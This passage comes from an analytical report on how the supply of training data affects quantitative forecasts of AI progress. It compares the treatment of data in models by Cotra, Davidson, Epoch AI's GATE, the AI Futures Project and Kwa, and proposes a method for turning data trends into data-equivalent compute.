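The value of those recordings depends on sample efficiency. If AI learned as efficiently as people do, 300 years of recordings would be far more than any trainee receives. If it needed 100,000 times as much experience as a person, they would teach it about as much as a person learns in one day. The 100,000 figure is too pessimistic for a model that already has broad training, but it shows why the two sides can disagree about whether the same plan would take months or decades.

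Getting access to firms' data could be a bigger obstacle than recording it, because firms do not want to help their competitors. AI companies now attract business customers by promising never to train on their data. Davidson expects firms to become more willing to share their data as AI becomes more capable, because an AI developer could then afford to pay a firm more than all its expected future profits, perhaps in the developer's own shares.

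Firms might still hold out for more. In Forethought's example, three companies that make bread, butter and cheese earn $1 a year each. If all three sold their data, the industry would earn $9. If only two sold, it would earn $5, and the third company would take $4 because the others need it. The two sellers would share the remaining $1, half of what they earned before, so no pair would gain by selling without the third. But a company offered an equal $3 share of the full deal might refuse in the hope of getting $4. All three would be better off selling together, but they may never agree to do so.

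Davidson puts more weight on exclusive deals, in which a developer trains a model on one firm's data for that firm's use only. Employees might resist, and firms might not trust the developer, but a company whose rivals had automated would find it hard to refuse for long. He guesses that AI would learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of a software intelligence explosion. Government departments and protected monopolies would face less competitive pressure to automate.

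Exclusive deals are the most likely to persuade firms, but they also keep each firm's data separate. Each model then has fewer examples to learn from, so this arrangement depends most on efficient learning. Reed expects firms and countries with valuable records to have more bargaining power than they realise. He thinks a developer could avoid bargaining by building its own factories and recording the workers, but that would be expensive, and AI could then progress only as fast as the developer could expand into the rest of the economy.

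## How existing forecasting models treat data

The best-known quantitative forecasts of AI progress have no separate variable for the supply of data. Most of them count better data as part of software progress, so their predicted dates stay the same if firms refuse to share their records or if expert tasks become harder to make. Some forecasters correct for this by hand.

### The structure they share

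Five models published between 2020 and 2026 follow much the same steps. Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report (2020) used the human brain to estimate how much compute advanced AI would need. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) added the effect of AI on research, and Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) added the wider economy. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group best known for the scenario AI 2027, released the AI Futures Model in December 2025. It simulates a single leading AI company. Thomas Kwa proposed a much smaller version of that model in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026).

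A forecaster begins with trends in inputs such as spending, chips and research staff. The model turns these into effective compute, then into a measure of capability:

effective compute = C × S

capability = F(C × S)

Here C is training compute, S is software efficiency (the multiplier from better software) and F is a rule chosen by the modeller. In most of the models, capable AI speeds up research, which makes S grow faster and leads to still more capable AI. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's time-horizon model leaves out this feedback.

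| Model | What effective compute determines | Feedback | Where data appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Whether a training run is large enough | None | In the amount of compute required |
| Davidson | Share of cognitive tasks AI can do | AI labour speeds up research | No separate variable |
| GATE | Share of work tasks AI can do | Extra output pays for more investment | Left out |
| AI Futures Model | Skill at coding and at choosing experiments | Both skills speed up software progress | Improves in proportion to algorithms |
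| Kwa | Share of AI research tasks AI can do | People concentrate on the remaining tasks | Inside software efficiency |

Different shortages would affect different steps. Too little text would reduce what a training run achieves with a given amount of compute, while a lack of good new tasks would slow the growth of S. A single capability score cannot represent a coverage gap, because more effective compute would then improve some skills but not others.

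### Cotra's and Davidson's models

Cotra forecast the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. She estimated how much compute it would take to train, then projected when a developer could afford that much, given cheaper chips, larger budgets and better algorithms. Her median forecast was 2050.

Data matters in this calculation because it raises the compute requirement. A larger network needs more training examples, and each example takes more compute if the model has to run for a long time before its success can be measured. But the forecast date is when someone can afford the compute, so the calculation in effect assumes that the examples will be available by then.

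Davidson kept the idea of a compute requirement but applied it to many tasks. He measures capability as the share of cognitive tasks that AI can do, weighting each task by how much people earned from it in 2020. He focuses on the time between AI that could automate 20% of these tasks and AI that could automate all of them. The forecaster specifies how much more effective compute the second level of AI requires than the first. As AI takes over research tasks, effective compute grows faster, so the remaining gap closes sooner.

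With Davidson's original settings, the model predicted that AI would become capable of all cognitive tasks in 2040. Compute and algorithms then progressed faster than he had assumed, and updated inputs give median dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

The model counts a task as one that AI can do only if organisations could profitably make the necessary changes within a year. A job that needed several years of recordings before AI could learn it would therefore not count, however large the training run. The model cannot produce that outcome, because in it effective compute alone determines which tasks AI can perform.

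Davidson's model includes other bottlenecks. For instance, unlimited AI labour would raise economic output only about fourfold if physical capital and technology stayed fixed. A modeller could impose a similar ceiling for data, though choosing its level would be difficult.

*Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds (2023)* raised concerns about dataset quality. The reviewer accepted that a breakthrough in synthetic data would help, but asked how the examples would accurately reflect the real world, both individually and in their overall mix. An answer would have to cover far more than web text, since Davidson's model includes every kind of cognitive work.

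### GATE

In GATE, an imaginary planner chooses how to divide the economy's output between consumption, ordinary capital and AI, aiming to maximise the value of consumption over time. Investment in chips and research raises effective compute, which automates more work and so increases output. The extra output can then be invested in more AI.

The GATE paper lists data availability and quality among the inputs its model leaves out. It also acknowledges that a single measure of effective compute cannot show how the value of a software improvement changes with scale. Epoch AI's online documentation states more explicitly that the model assumes capabilities improve only through more physical computation and better algorithms.

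The omission could matter a great deal because output feeds back into investment. If scarce data reduced the amount of work that each extra chip could automate, output would grow less and the planner would have less reason to buy the next chip. The model includes several other limits on growth, including the cost of expanding chip production quickly, limited energy, and the heat released by computation. These all restrict the supply of compute or its effect on the economy, and none represents a shortage of data.

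An optional part of GATE lets investors start out unsure how much automation a given amount of compute will bring, then learn from the results. A user could explore a future in which compute brings less automation than expected, but the model would not distinguish a lack of data from any other cause.

With median settings, GATE projects human-level AI in 2034. Epoch AI recommends the model mainly for studying the general dynamics of automation and does not present such dates as its own forecasts.

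### The AI Futures Model and its data assumption

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. It assigns fixed shares of an AI company's compute to training, experiments and running AI programmers. The share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. Human and AI coding labour combine with experiment compute to determine how many useful experiments the company can run.

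A second skill, research taste, determines how much the company learns from each experiment. Multiplying taste by the number of experiments gives research effort, which drives software efficiency:

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × research effort

The constant β controls how quickly further improvements become harder to find. The new value of S feeds back into effective compute, and the cycle repeats.

The forecast also needs a starting trend in capability. The original version used METR's time horizon. A 2026 update from the AI Futures Project added two alternatives, company revenue and coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. A simple version of the uplift method shows how such a trend produces a date. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, put uplift at 2 and guessed that it would have to reach 20 for full automation of coding. He assumed that uplift minus 1 would double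 every five months:

number of doublings = log2((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 4.2

That takes about 21 months.

The full model also includes automation and changes in compute and staff, but it has no separate trend for data. The AI Futures Project says that it implicitly treats progress in data as proportional to progress in algorithms. If k is the constant of proportionality, and growth is measured in doublings per year, the assumption amounts to this:

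growth from data = k × growth from algorithms

growth of S = (1 + k) × growth from algorithms

The assumption is convenient because past growth in S already includes both sources, so the forecaster never has to estimate k. It is fairly harmless while both sources keep growing at their usual rates, but it matters more once AI starts to speed up research.

Suppose algorithms and data each contribute one doubling of software efficiency a year, and automation then triples the pace of algorithmic progress. If data improves in proportion to algorithms, its pace also triples, so software efficiency doubles six times a year and twelve doublings take two years. If data keeps improving at its old pace, efficiency doubles four times a year and twelve doublings take three years. If data stops improving, efficiency doubles three times a year and twelve doublings take four years.

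The model could also underestimate the pace of progress if AI systems learned to build good training tasks faster than they found new algorithms. In either case, the assumption has a larger effect if data accounts for more of past progress, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most software progress may come from better data.

The 2026 update to the AI Futures Model added a simulation of the leading company's training run, because software improvements take effect only after a company has trained a model with them. The change made very fast takeoffs less likely. It also shows that modellers can add a missing step when it seems important, but the model has no comparable wait for new data. In the same update, the group calls the idea that a single number for training compute determines capability "increasingly fraught".

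### Lifland's adjustment

In December 2025, the model's median with the parameters of Eli Lifland, another of its developers, was late 2030, but he adjusted it to mid-2032. His two main reasons were that the model might contain mistakes or omit something important, and that data might be a bottleneck. He thought that modelling data would lengthen the forecast "a bit", at least if developers could not fully rely on synthetic data.

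Lifland didn't say how much of the year and a half was due to data, and the first reason may well account for more of it. He moved the 90th percentile much further, from 2062 to 2085, which allows for a small chance of a very long delay. He had also chosen a later date than the earlier AI 2027 model produced, 2030 instead of December 2028, and came to think that this had been wise.

These dates are for the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. They are easy to mistake for forecasts of human-level AI in general. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives Lifland's adjustment for each milestone, as of January 2026:

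| Milestone | Lifland's median compared with the model's | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | About 1.5 years later | Model error and possible data bottlenecks |
| AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | About 1.5 years earlier | The model omits automated hardware research and wider economic automation |

Lifland's median for the broader milestone was January 2035. Together, the two adjustments shorten the gap between the milestones by about three years. This would be surprising if data were his main worry, because data on software is unusually plentiful, while matching top experts at nearly everything would require skills that few people have recorded. Lifland may still expect scarce data to delay the broader milestone, but he gives more weight to automated hardware research and the wider economy.

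Kokotajlo also considers data efficiency a plausible weakness of current AI systems, but he doubts that AI has to overcome this weakness before it can speed up AI research. He thinks much larger versions of current systems, trained on far more varied reinforcement learning environments, could automate most or all of that research. His argument makes data efficiency less important, but it depends on developers obtaining those environments.

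AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) has since brought Lifland's median for the Automated Coder forward from early 2032 to mid-2030, a shift about as large as his whole correction. The main reason was faster growth in METR's time horizon, which Lifland now estimated to double every 4.5 months instead of every 5.5. This was evidence about capabilities, and he did not withdraw his concern about data. The next update repeated both of his reasons for expecting the Automated Coder later than the model does.

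Lifland accounts for data limits by adjusting his forecast outside the model, and he combines this adjustment with one for unknown errors. A reader who thinks data is plentiful therefore cannot remove the data adjustment separately. Lifland would also have to use his judgment to update it for new evidence, such as a rise in the price of expert tasks.

### Kwa's eight-parameter model

Kwa wanted a version that was easier to understand and less sensitive to the time horizon. In the AI Futures Model, a single parameter for whether the horizon grows faster than exponentially could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. His model drops the time horizon and research taste and uses two equations:

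dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = σ(v × [log(C × S) − log E])

The function σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which rises from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve. The first two factors in the first equation, (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ, make up research output. The other symbols have these meanings and values:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value or range |
|---|---|---|
| S | Software efficiency | Grows at a rate of 5× a year in January 2026 |
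| L | Human research labour | Doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| C | Compute | Grows 2.6× a year until 2029; growth then falls from 2× to 1.25× a year between 2030 and 2058 |
| f | Share of AI research tasks that AI automates | 25% to 50% in January 2026 |
| α | Returns to labour | 12% to 35% of α + ζ |
| ζ | Returns to compute | The rest of α + ζ, which is 0.8 to 1 |
| β | How quickly software progress gets harder | 0.3 to 1 |
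| v | How quickly capability becomes automation | 1/v is 1.5 to 4.2 |
| E | Effective compute at which AI automates half of the tasks | Follows from f in January 2026 |

Kwa calls the ranges educated guesses, based on other models and on asking around. He ran the model many times, drawing values at random from triangular distributions over these ranges.

The first equation gives the speed of software progress. People work only on tasks that AI can't do, so L researchers concentrate on the remaining share, 1 − f. When AI automates half the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as much human labour, and at 99% it gets a hundred times as much. But returns to labour diminish steeply, so with α at about 0.21, the middle of its range, a hundred times as much labour per task raises research output only about 2.6-fold.

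The second equation links effective compute to automation. Rearranging it gives a simpler form:

1 / (1 − f) = 1 + (C × S / E)^v

Going from 50% to 99% automation requires effective compute to grow by a factor of 99^(1/v). That factor is about 1,000 at the fast end of Kwa's range for v, 490,000 in the middle and 240 million at the slow end. Effective compute initially grows about 13-fold a year (2.6 × 5), so the middle case would take about five years at that rate. The simulated date is somewhat later because compute and staff grow more slowly after 2029, which also slows software progress.

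The median simulation passes 99% automation in 2032. Kwa's summary puts this in late 2032 and his later discussion puts it in mid-2032, but the difference is small for such a rough model. By 2035, most simulations have research output 300 to 3,000 times higher than at the start, and software efficiency at least 1,000 times higher.

The date depends mainly on β and v. It moves to 2034 if β is 0.9. It moves into 2036 only if 1/v is above 3.6, meaning effective compute has to grow more than 37-fold to raise automation from 50% to 73%. A date after 2036 would require both β and 1/v to be high. Kwa does not think he can test the model on the past, because AI automated very little research before 2025.

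Compute appears in both equations: C^ζ in the first represents compute used for research, and C × S in the second is the effective compute of the best AI. With ζ at about 0.69, the middle of its range, doubling compute speeds up software progress by about 61% and also directly doubles the best AI's effective compute. Doubling the human staff would speed up software progress by only about 16% and would not directly affect the AI. Kwa likewise finds that growth in compute raises research output more than growth in labour does, even after counting automation.

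When a forecasting model uses one compute trend for both experiments and training, a slowdown in compute affects both. A shortage of data could weaken the AI models a company trains without reducing the number of experiments it can run, so it would affect the two equations differently.

Kwa describes three of his assumptions as conservative: AI never automates every task, tasks cannot substitute for one another, and capability does not grow faster than exponentially unless its inputs do. These assumptions delay automation in the model, but they do not account for a data shortage. The model has no separate term for data, and its starting rate of fivefold growth in S includes gains from better data as well as from algorithms.

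Kwa concludes from this and similar models that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or someone deliberately slows it. He defines a wall as a combination of slower growth in compute and labour, no breakthroughs in architecture, and companies running out of useful new ways to spend their resources. A lasting shortage of data could contribute to the last of these. His conclusion therefore depends on software progress continuing, and it offers little evidence on whether a data shortage would interrupt that progress.

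### Adding a delay for long-task data

In 2025, a critic of AI 2027 added a delay to its forecast to account for missing data. The scenario predicted a superhuman coder by March 2027, and its developers thought such a coder would need to handle real projects that take a person about six months. The critic argued that models could learn to do this only from full records of long projects, called workflow data, and that almost none of this data is public.

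The critic built a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs, to estimate how long collecting such data would take. Several quantities were uncertain:

- how much usable material companies already hold;
- how many projects a model must see, and how good the work in them must be;
- whether records of six-month projects would help with longer ones;
- whether records from software would help in other fields.

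In AI 2027, companies pay 20,000 people to record long tasks. One critic thought this could be more than enough or far too little, depending on the simulation's inputs. The possible delay ranged from a few years to several decades. Because there is so little evidence for any of the inputs, the simulation mainly shows how much the result depends on them.

Progress since then gives some reason to doubt the longest delays. If models needed workflow records for each increase in task length, METR's time horizon should have grown more slowly as tasks became longer. Instead, by April 2026, the AI Futures Project had concluded that the horizon was growing faster than they had thought. But those tasks were still much shorter than six months, so the shortage might appear later.

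Adding a delay has different effects from slowing a trend inside the model. The next table, with times in years, uses Kwa's starting rates, under which effective compute grows 13-fold a year, and ignores feedback. The slower trend has half as many software doublings a year, which reduces annual software progress from 5-fold to about 2.2-fold.

| Required growth in effective compute | No data limit | Two-year delay added | Slower software trend |
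|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000-fold | 2.7 | 4.7 | 3.9 |
| 1 million-fold | 5.4 | 7.4 | 7.8 |
| 1 billion-fold | 8.1 | 10.1 | 11.8 |

The two-year delay postpones every milestone equally. The slower trend adds little delay at first, but the delay grows over time and exceeds two years before the second milestone. In a model with feedback, the slower trend would also postpone the automation of research, which would delay later progress further.

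Adding the whole collection time to the forecast also assumes that companies start collecting data only when everything else is ready. If they start now, the milestone arrives on the date the model predicts or the date the data is ready, whichever is later. A four-year collection effort would delay a milestone three years away by one year, and would not delay one five years away.

A fixed delay therefore best suits a single large data gap that companies can fill once, such as a lack of recordings of six-month software projects. If each new level of capability needs data that is harder to obtain than the last, a slower trend fits better.

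## How to replace the compute trend with a data trend

A forecaster can add a data limit to a compute-based model without rebuilding it. To do this, the forecaster converts the supply of data into the amount of training compute it can support, then uses that amount in place of the compute trend wherever a shortage of data would hold back training. Parts of this method come from published work, but the combination and every step marked as new in the table are original to this report and have no track record in forecasting.

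| Step | What the forecaster does | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Converts data into data-equivalent compute | Rearranges a formula from Villalobos and colleagues |
| 2 | Limits training compute to what the data supports | New, but extends a correction by Whitfill and colleagues |
| 3 | Makes the two series agree at the switch date | New |
| 4 | Keeps the compute trend for research | New |
| 5 | Separates better data from better algorithms | Millidge proposed the split; the equations are new |

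### Step 1: Convert data into compute

Data-equivalent compute is the training compute that a given amount of data can support at the compute-optimal split between parameters and tokens. It comes from the formula that Villalobos and colleagues used to link training compute to D, the number of tokens, with k tokens per parameter in place of their 20:

C_D = 6D²/k

D is squared because model size should grow in proportion to data. Training twice as many parameters on twice as many tokens takes four times the compute. If data grows by a factor g each year and k stays the same, data-equivalent compute grows by g².

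Villalobos and colleagues estimate that training sets for language models grew about 2.4-fold a year between 2010 and 2024, with a 95% interval of 1.9 to 3.0. Squaring these figures gives growth in data-equivalent compute of 5.8-fold a year, with a range of 3.5 to 9.1. Training compute for frontier models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, so the two have grown at roughly the same pace.

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* made a similar conversion but also counted images, video and audio. It estimated that developers would have the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens by 2030, which could support training runs of 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. At 20 tokens per parameter, the formula above gives 4.8 × 10^28 to 1.2 × 10^32 FLOP, which is close enough for estimates this rough.

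Squaring also magnifies the uncertainty, turning a 50-fold range in tokens into a 2,500-fold range in compute. The usual estimate of public text is 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. At 20 tokens per parameter, that interval corresponds to between 3 × 10^27 and 3 × 10^29 FLOP. Compute growing fivefold a year would take almost three years to go from the low end of that range to the high end.

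### Step 2: Limit training compute

The simplest rule feeds the forecasting model the smaller of the two figures:

X = the smaller of C and C_D

C is the training compute in the original forecast, and X is the data-limited training compute. This rule assumes that compute beyond what the data supports doesn't improve the model. Pretraining experiments suggest this is too pessimistic, because larger models learn somewhat more from the same text.

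A forecaster can allow for that by using the scaling law to find the compute-optimal budget with the same loss, as Whitfill and colleagues did for individual models. Applied to a whole trend, this gives the following formula whenever C is larger than C_D:

X = C_D × [(a + b × (C/C_D)^(−a)) / (a + b)]^(−(a+b)/(ab))

Here a and b are the scaling law's exponents on parameters and data. The next table uses the corrected constants and assumes that data stops growing when compute overtakes it, while compute keeps growing fivefold a year. All figures are multiples of their value at that point.

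| Years after the crossing | Compute | X, smaller of the two | X, scaling law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 25 | 1 | 11 |
| 3 | 125 | 1 | 21 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 1 | 40 |

Under the scaling law, the data limit is hardly noticeable in the first year, when X grows fourfold instead of fivefold. In the fifth year, X grows by less than a third. So a forecaster who sees no slowdown soon after the crossing can't conclude that data has stopped mattering.

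If data keeps growing but too slowly to keep up with compute, both rules eventually give the same growth rate, g² a year. Substitution adds at most a one-time factor of 56, or about two and a half years of growth at the recent pace. The choice of rule therefore matters most in the years just after the crossing, and the data trend determines the long-run pace.

### Step 3: Match the two series

A forecasting model includes a fitted link between effective compute and capability. If the data series starts at a different level from the compute series, switching to it produces a false jump in forecast capability.

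Switching from compute to data-equivalent compute could cause a large jump in the series. DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on 33 trillion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, that gives a data-equivalent compute of 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 34 times the compute DeepSeek used for pretraining, because DeepSeek trained on far more text per parameter than the dense optimum. A forecaster who switched series at that point would add more than two years of compute growth at once.

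To avoid this, the forecaster keeps the old level and takes only the growth from the data trend:

X(t) = C(t₀) × [D(t) / D(t₀)]²

The switch date, t₀, is when data starts to limit training. The formula is equivalent to setting k to the ratio that developers use, about 670 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Whitfill and colleagues relied on a similar principle when they applied their results to METR's models. Those models did not have to be compute-optimal, as long as their distance from the optimum stayed about the same.

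The forecaster has to choose a switch date only if data already limits training. Otherwise, with a realistic k, the switch date is calculated as the date when C passes C_D, and the series meet there without adjustment.

Matching can make the limit look tighter than it is, because developers could use fewer tokens per parameter. Lowering the ratio from 670 to 240, Nesov's estimate for sparse models, would let the same text support 2.8 times as much compute, though the larger models would cost more to run. In the forecast, this is a one-time rise in C_D equivalent to about eight months of growth.

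### Step 4: Keep the compute trend for research

Researchers still have chips for experiments when text is scarce. A forecast that replaces the compute trend with a data trend everywhere would therefore show research slowing for no reason.

Thomas Kwa's model, from METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, uses one compute series in both of its equations. The equation for software efficiency, S, keeps C. In the other, X replaces C in determining f, the share of research tasks that AI automates:

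f = σ(v × [log(X × S) − log E])

Data still affects research indirectly, as weaker AI leaves more tasks for people to do. This effect is modest because Kwa assumes steeply diminishing returns to labour.

Kwa's equations also make step 3 easy. The constant E comes from the share of tasks that AI automated in January 2026. If a forecaster starts the data series in that month and every value is off by the same factor, E changes by that factor and the forecast stays the same.

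The amount of data needed depends on the compute trend in the original model. In Kwa's model, compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, so data has to grow only 1.6-fold a year to keep up. If compute instead grew fivefold a year, as it has for frontier training runs, data would have to grow 2.2-fold a year. A data trend between those two rates would therefore be a limit in the second case but not in the first.

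Kwa explains in a comment on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) that only training compute enters effective compute in the AI Futures Model. The forecaster therefore replaces only training compute with the data trend. This has wider effects than in Kwa's own model because effective compute also determines research taste and how efficiently AI does the tasks it has already automated.

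That model assumes a fixed split of compute between training and other uses. This could become unrealistic, because a developer that gained less from larger training runs would probably move some chips to experiments. But if the final training run takes about a tenth of research compute, as it did at OpenAI in 2024, moving half of that to experiments would increase experiment compute by only about 5%.

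The time-horizon model of Whitfill and colleagues shows how much this step matters. Before they assume that training and experiment compute grow together, their result is:

growth of time horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + (λ/β) × growth of experiment compute)

Here γ is the effect of effective compute on the time horizon, and λ/β is the effect of experiment compute on software. When data is the limit, the first growth rate inside the brackets becomes twice the growth rate of data. If data stops growing, experiment compute continues on its old trend, and λ/β is 0.95, the time horizon would double every 14 months instead of every 7. Replacing both compute terms with the data trend would wrongly predict no progress in this case.

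### Step 5: Separate data from algorithms

The 14-month figure assumes that software keeps improving at its old rate. But part of that improvement comes from better data, and may depend on the same supply that has stopped growing.

Following Millidge, the forecaster splits software efficiency into two factors:

S = A × Q

A is the gain from better algorithms and Q is the gain from better data, both measured as compute multipliers. The formula for effective compute depends on what the data trend, X, measures. If X measures only the number of tokens, Q is a separate gain and effective compute is X × A × Q. If X also includes data quality, for example by tracking the value of expert examples, it already contains Q and effective compute is X × A. Multiplying that X by all of S would count the same data gains twice.

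Counting data gains twice causes an error that grows quickly. Suppose software efficiency grows fivefold a year and half of that growth, on a logarithmic scale, comes from data. Algorithms and data then each contribute a factor of about 2.24 a year. Counting the data gains twice overstates the yearly growth in effective compute by that same factor, which compounds to about 56 after five years.

The experiment in Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* gives rough shares for the split. Its gains from data and recipes overlap, so a forecaster should divide the joint gain instead of using both separate gains. Using both would overstate the total nearly threefold over six years.

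Confusing units can cause a similar mistake. If better text makes each token as useful as 1.5 old ones, data-equivalent compute rises by a factor of 1.5², or 2.25. But if a study reports that better text saves a factor of 1.5 in compute, the gain is already measured in compute, so the forecaster shouldn't square it.

In Kwa's model, separating the two sources changes the equation for software growth. With s as data's share of software progress and R as research output, it becomes:

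growth of S = (1 − s) × R × S^(−β) + growth of Q

If Q grows in proportion to algorithms, as the AI Futures Project still assumed in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the equation reduces to the original one. If better data runs out, Q stops growing and only the first term remains. In the time-horizon example above, also losing half of software progress would lengthen the doubling time from 14 months to about 29.

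Multiplying X by A also assumes that algorithmic gains are as useful when data is scarce as when it is plentiful. Some algorithms help a model learn more from each token, while others only save parameters. Under strict pairing, a gain that only saves parameters does not help a data-limited run. A gain that only reduces the data needed counts twice as much as usual on a logarithmic scale, because the formula squares D. The standard calculation is right only if software progress comes equally from both kinds of saving, and researchers at Epoch AI could not reliably measure the split.

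### Why the rest of the model still works

Many forecasting models assume that capability rises by a constant amount each time effective compute is multiplied by ten. With software held constant, this is a straight line in the logarithm of compute, with some starting level m and slope n:

capability = m + n × log C

Substituting 6D²/k for C gives:

capability = m + n × log(6/k) + 2n × log D

The relationship is still a straight line, with twice the slope and a different starting level, so the forecaster can keep everything in the model that follows from capability. The slope doubles because, with k fixed, ten times as much data comes with a model ten times larger, which takes 100 times the compute to train, not because data is twice as important as compute.

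*Q2.5 2026 timelines update* uses a relationship of this kind for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The index was rising by about 15 points a year. If effective compute were growing tenfold a year, a tenfold increase in training compute would raise the index by 15 points, and a tenfold increase in data at fixed k would raise it by 30.

The same algebra explains why the historical record can't show which trend to use. If k stays constant, the logarithms of C and D move together, so a model based on either one fits the past equally well. Villalobos and colleagues found this in practice when their data-based and compute-based projections of training set size nearly coincided until about 2030.

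When k changes, the two series diverge, as they did between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A large collection of such cases could in principle show which series predicts capability better. But developers change k for reasons such as making models cheaper to serve or adopting sparse designs, and those changes also affect capability.

### Choosing a data trend

The choice of data trend usually matters more than the details of the conversion. The table lists four possible trends. The figures for bought data assume constant prices and use the pretraining formula, which nobody has shown to hold for this kind of data.

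| Trend | Yearly growth in data | Yearly growth in data-equivalent compute | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed stock | None | None | Public text, once developers use nearly all of the good part |
| Slow growth | 0% to 10% | 0% to 21% | Things people publish for their own reasons |
| Bought with spending | 1.9-fold to 4-fold | 3.6-fold to 16-fold | Expert examples and purpose-built tasks |
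| Made by AI | Depends on compute and capability | Up to the compute trend | Work that a program can check |

A fixed stock is also the right choice for gains from filtering, which *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes as using up a finite stock. In that case, both Q and D should level off.

The slow trend comes from Villalobos and colleagues' range for growth in indexed web text. So many old links disappear that the web could need around 10% new pages a year to stay the same size. They doubted that growth could be much faster, because output per user on sites such as Twitter and Wikipedia had stayed roughly constant. Epoch AI expected the web to grow by 50% by 2030, which also falls within the range if measured from 2024.

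For most forecasts, slow growth in data is almost the same as no growth. Even if data grows 10% a year, data-equivalent compute takes more than three and a half years to double, while frontier training compute doubles in about five months. A new type of data is better modeled as a one-time increase. Epoch AI thought that images, video and audio might triple the available data, which would raise data-equivalent compute ninefold, enough for about 16 months of growth at the frontier compute trend.

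Bought data could grow much faster. Millidge guesses that AI companies' spending on data has grown threefold to fourfold a year, about as fast as their spending on compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, data has to grow only 2.2-fold a year to keep up, so at Millidge's rates, data prices could rise by 34% to 79% a year before data fell behind. Depue forecasts slower growth, with spending on data reaching $100 billion a year by 2030. That is growth of about 1.9-fold a year, and data would fall slightly behind even at constant prices.

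Those calculations apply to data that experts can produce in useful amounts. Paying people to write ordinary text is far less practical. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would write 70 trillion words in a year and earn hundreds of billions of dollars. That is about 88 trillion tokens, nearly as much as all the distinct, usable text on the indexed web. Doubling the stock this way would support only about ten months of further growth in compute.

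A forecaster who uses this trend should also check the company's total budget. Villalobos and colleagues expect that if data became the bottleneck, developers would eventually spend more on data than on compute. Beyond some point, money for data would have to come out of the budget for chips, which would also slow the compute trend in the research equation.

### When AI makes the data

With the other three trends, the forecaster can specify the supply of data before running the forecasting model. The supply of AI-generated data depends on how much compute the developer has and how good its AI models are, so the forecasting model has to calculate that supply as it runs.

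The volume of such data is unlikely to be the problem. A model with N active parameters needs about 2N operations to write a token and 6N to train on one. Transformer reports guesses that developers use around 20% of their compute to generate data. If the final training run uses 10% and the generator is the same size as the new model, the developer can write this many tokens for each token in the run:

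(20% / 2N) / (10% / 6N) = 6

In practice the number would be lower because chips usually work less efficiently when generating text than when training. But the ratio does not depend on N or total compute, so as a company grows, its capacity to generate text keeps pace with what its training runs need.

The value of generated text depends on its yield, the share that teaches the next model something useful. Suppose a developer can generate six times as many tokens as a training run needs. If one token in six is as good as fresh human data, generated text can supply the whole run and compute becomes the limit again. If only one in a hundred is, generated text supplies 6% of the run. Yield is probably highest for mathematics and code, where programs can check the answers.

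Better AI could raise the yield, which creates a feedback loop. Suppose a 1% increase in effective compute raises the supply of useful data by ε%. If no other source of data is growing and data is the limit, then:

growth of X = 2ε × growth of S / (1 − 2ε)

Growth is measured in doublings per year. If software efficiency grows fivefold a year, X grows about 1.5-fold a year when ε is 0.1, 2.9-fold when it is 0.2 and fivefold when it is 0.25. Whether data is a serious limit therefore depends on modest differences in ε, which nobody has measured.

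The formula gives unlimited growth as ε approaches 0.5, but the rule in step 2 keeps X from exceeding C, so the model returns to its original compute trend if data becomes abundant. The model's structure changes by one variable and one equation, and the equations for research and automation stay the same.

That protection covers only the amount of data. If AI also makes data better than anything people could produce, Q grows with capability and compute doesn't directly cap it. A forecaster would then need to assume how much harder each improvement becomes, as Kwa's model does for algorithms. Forethought expects data to be harder to improve above the level of human experts.

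### Where the method fails

The method uses the total amount of data, so it can't represent a skill for which no data exists. Trillions more tokens of web text would raise C_D without teaching a model to do a job that nobody has recorded. *Long-form data bottlenecks might stall AI progress for years* discusses one example, the lack of records of long projects.

One possible repair is to limit the share of tasks that AI can automate to the share covered by some data:

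f = κ × σ(v × [log(X × S) − log E])

Here κ is the share of research tasks with at least some useful data. If κ is 95%, AI in Kwa's model cannot automate 99% of the work, however much compute the developer has. Human researchers could concentrate on the remaining 5%, but that would raise research output only about 1.9-fold if returns to labour are at the middle of Kwa's range. The forecast date for 99% automation would depend on when someone collects the missing data.

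Estimating κ would require a list of research tasks and the data available for each, which no public source provides. The value of κ could also fall over time if AI invents techniques that lack training data, a problem Forethought calls a paradigm tax.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes most of the tokens itself while attempting tasks, so a token count mainly measures compute. The scarce input is tasks. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (May 2025) judged that a shortage of useful environments was limiting this training, and that AI companies had enough compute for perhaps 30 times as much reinforcement learning as OpenAI had used for o3. It expected the supply of environments to catch up fairly soon.

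A forecaster can still estimate how much compute a set of tasks will support:

reinforcement learning compute = tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt × operations per token

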